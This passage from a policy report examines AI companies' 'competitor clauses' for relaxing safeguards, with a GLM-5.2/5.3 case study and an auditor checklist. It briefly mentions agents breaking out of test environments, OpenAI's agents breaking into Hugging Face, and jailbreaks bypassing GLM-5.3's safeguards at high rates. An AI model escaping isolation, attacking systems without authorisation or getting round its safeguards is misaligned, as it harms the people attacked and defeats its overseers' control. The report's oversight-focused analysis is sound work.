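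Competitor clauses should therefore not allow a company to weaken safeguards against accidents and loss of control, such as isolating a model during testing and monitoring its actions. A company's own agents are just as likely to break out of a test environment whether or not a competitor's agents could do so too. The quoted text of OpenAI's clause doesn't make this exception. It allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards for a whole "capability area", which in cybersecurity would include both filters against criminals and protection against the model's own unauthorised attacks.

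### How one company's decision affects the others

Even a correct judgement about one model can start a race to weaken safeguards. Williams and colleagues argue that competitor clauses in effect let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone else. If that company abandons its safeguards, several others may relax theirs at once to avoid a disadvantage. This would be faster than the gradual drift that post-AI baselines can cause.

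OpenAI's fourth condition is meant to prevent such a race, but it sets a very low minimum. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attackers and a competitor's stop 10%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 11% and still be more protective than the competitor. Only the condition about overall risk could rule this out, and that condition depends on OpenAI's estimate of how many attackers would switch.

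The weaker safeguards can also outlast the reason for them. If two companies relax their filters because of a third, and the third then fixes its model, each of the first two can still point to the other and say that strengthening its own filters alone would achieve little. Neither has to strengthen its filters first unless the original decisions had an expiry date.

A race isn't inevitable, because even a company that publishes its weights may hold back for a while. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The safeguards were still easy to get around in later tests, so the delay doesn't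 seem to have made the model safe.

### Whether others' recklessness is an excuse

Some critics think it is a mistake to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor's, because this makes an unacceptable total risk seem normal. If a laboratory's security were so poor that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, few people would find this acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless.

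Because the example is about accidents, a correct calculation of marginal risk leads to the critics' conclusion. One such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21% chance between them. The second adds almost as much risk as the first, so a manager who called its marginal risk small would have miscalculated.

For misuse, a better comparison is a pharmacist who stops asking for prescriptions because the pharmacist next door never asks for them. The first pharmacist may be right that refusing to sell would prevent few poisonings. Most people would still want both to check prescriptions and expect a regulator to make them. The objection is therefore strongest against treating the other company's behaviour as fixed when the two companies could agree on a standard or a government could impose one.

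The competitor clauses rely explicitly on the added risk being small. Defenders of AI companies reply that developers do this work because they think their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, not because they add little risk. That may be a fair account of why many people work at these companies, but it doesn't justify the clauses.

A more convincing reply is that a company acting alone may give up a lot and protect nobody. This is a real problem, and Anthropic's 2025 clause at least addressed it by committing the company to seek regulation. Google DeepMind said that some of its measures would reduce risk effectively only if all the relevant organisations adopted them. Both statements support a common standard, but they don't show that each company should weaken its safeguards while it waits for one.

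Companies in other dangerous industries can rarely use a competitor's poor record to justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The European transport rule described earlier compares a new system with the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause lets a company move towards the worst safeguards on the market.

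The closest parallel they give is research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may think one more adds fairly little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI companies that use similar reasoning are not.

Courts may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would have made no difference. In some jurisdictions, a court could still hold all five operators liable. A company that adopts a safeguard and later removes it would also struggle to claim that it didn't foresee the danger.

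### GLM-5.2 as a test case

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how a competitor clause might work in practice. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated the model and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test on it.

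A lag of a few months matters when models improve this fast, even though this at first appears to be the situation the clauses describe. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared GLM-5.2 with closed models whose developers had switched off their external filters. One test measured how far the models got in building exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and another used difficult hacking puzzles.

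| Model | Exploit-building goals reached | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

An attacker who had to use GLM-5.2 instead of Mythos Preview would lose a great deal of ability, so GLM-5.2 would have been a poor reason to weaken Mythos Preview's safeguards. It is a better reason to reconsider the cyber filters on Opus 4.6, an older model that CAISI found about as capable as GLM-5.2. AISI similarly found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of closed models four to seven months older.

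The evidence on GLM-5.2's safeguards is more mixed than SaferAI's result suggests. CAISI gave the model 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused in ten longer exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. The results of the two evaluations are therefore consistent for tasks that could serve either attack or defence, and differ mainly because CAISI also tested obviously harmful requests.

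Skilled attackers can remove these refusals, as they can from any open-weight model, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easy the model is to misuse. The refusals may still stop some novices, at least until someone shares a copy without them.

GLM-5.2 probably meets the awareness condition for anyone who follows cybersecurity. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on its abilities within ten days of its release. Switching is fairly easy for people with technical skills. CAISI ran the model on expensive data-centre chips, but attackers could rent such chips or use outside services that host the model. Neither evaluation tested what attackers could do by combining GLM-5.2 with a closed model, so it is still unknown whether GLM-5.2 meets the third condition.

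Legitimate users can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. If defenders can get the help they need from an open model, a closed model's strict filters hinder them less, which weakens the case for relaxing those filters. A company that claims attackers can easily switch should explain why its own customers can't. One good answer might be that its model is much better at the work, but then attackers would also lose something by switching.

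The successor, GLM-5.3, has narrowed the gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

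These results come from Anthropic, a competitor that could use them to argue for restrictions on Z.ai or to justify relaxing its own filters, so a reviewer should want independent confirmation. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they also note the benefits to defenders. That conclusion would be hard to reconcile with a claim that weak safeguards on a more capable Claude model would add almost nothing.

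If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, safeguards against skilled attackers will be most valuable soon after a closed model's release. A company could reasonably plan to relax some of them on older models once open models have caught up. It would have much less reason to relax them on its newest model, where competitive pressure is usually strongest.

### What an auditor should demand

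An auditor checking such a decision should start by assuming that the original safeguards stay in place. The company should then provide the following evidence.

1. **An available competitor.** The company names the exact model and version, and shows that the attackers in question can get it. A model that is unreleased or restricted to vetted users doesn't count for the general public.
2. **Equal ability on the dangerous tasks.** Independent evaluators run the same tests on both models with safeguards removed as far as possible. They report results for each step of an attack, because similar overall scores can hide different strengths.
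3. **Weaker protection in practice.** The evaluators attack the competitor's safeguards as a real user would, including the hosted versions and any altered copies in circulation. They also test the company's proposed safeguards, since the public needs to know how much protection it would lose.
4. **An estimate of switching for each group.** The company gives separate figures for novices, experts and states, with a range for each. If the evidence fits anything from 60% to 99% of attackers switching, the auditor should use 60%.
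5. **A test of both models together.** Some evaluators get only the competitor's model, and others also get the company's model with the weaker safeguards. If the second group does clearly better, the change adds risk.
6. **No change to protection against accidents.** Isolation, monitoring and similar measures remain at their original level.
7. **A specific benefit.** The company says which legitimate requests the change would allow, and why the people making them can't use the competitor's model or apply for vetted access.
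8. **The total risk.** It reports the risk compared with a world without AI, as well as the small amount it expects to add. It also estimates what would happen if other companies made the same change.
9. **An expiry date and a way back.** The decision lapses after a few months unless the company renews it with new evidence. If the competitor improves its safeguards or withdraws its model, the company restores its own.

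The last requirement rules out using a competitor clause to justify publishing a model's weights, because the company couldn't reverse the decision. The company should also publish its evidence, leaving out details that would help attackers. In its clause, OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards are stronger than the competitor's, but outsiders also need to see how it reached its conclusion about overall risk.

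A narrow request could pass this test. Suppose a company wants to let an older model search for software flaws that GLM-5.2 can already find, while still blocking exploit building. Evaluators can compare the two models on the same flaws, and the company can restore the filter the same day if the results are wrong. A request to relax all cyber safeguards on the company's newest model would probably fail the second item on the list.
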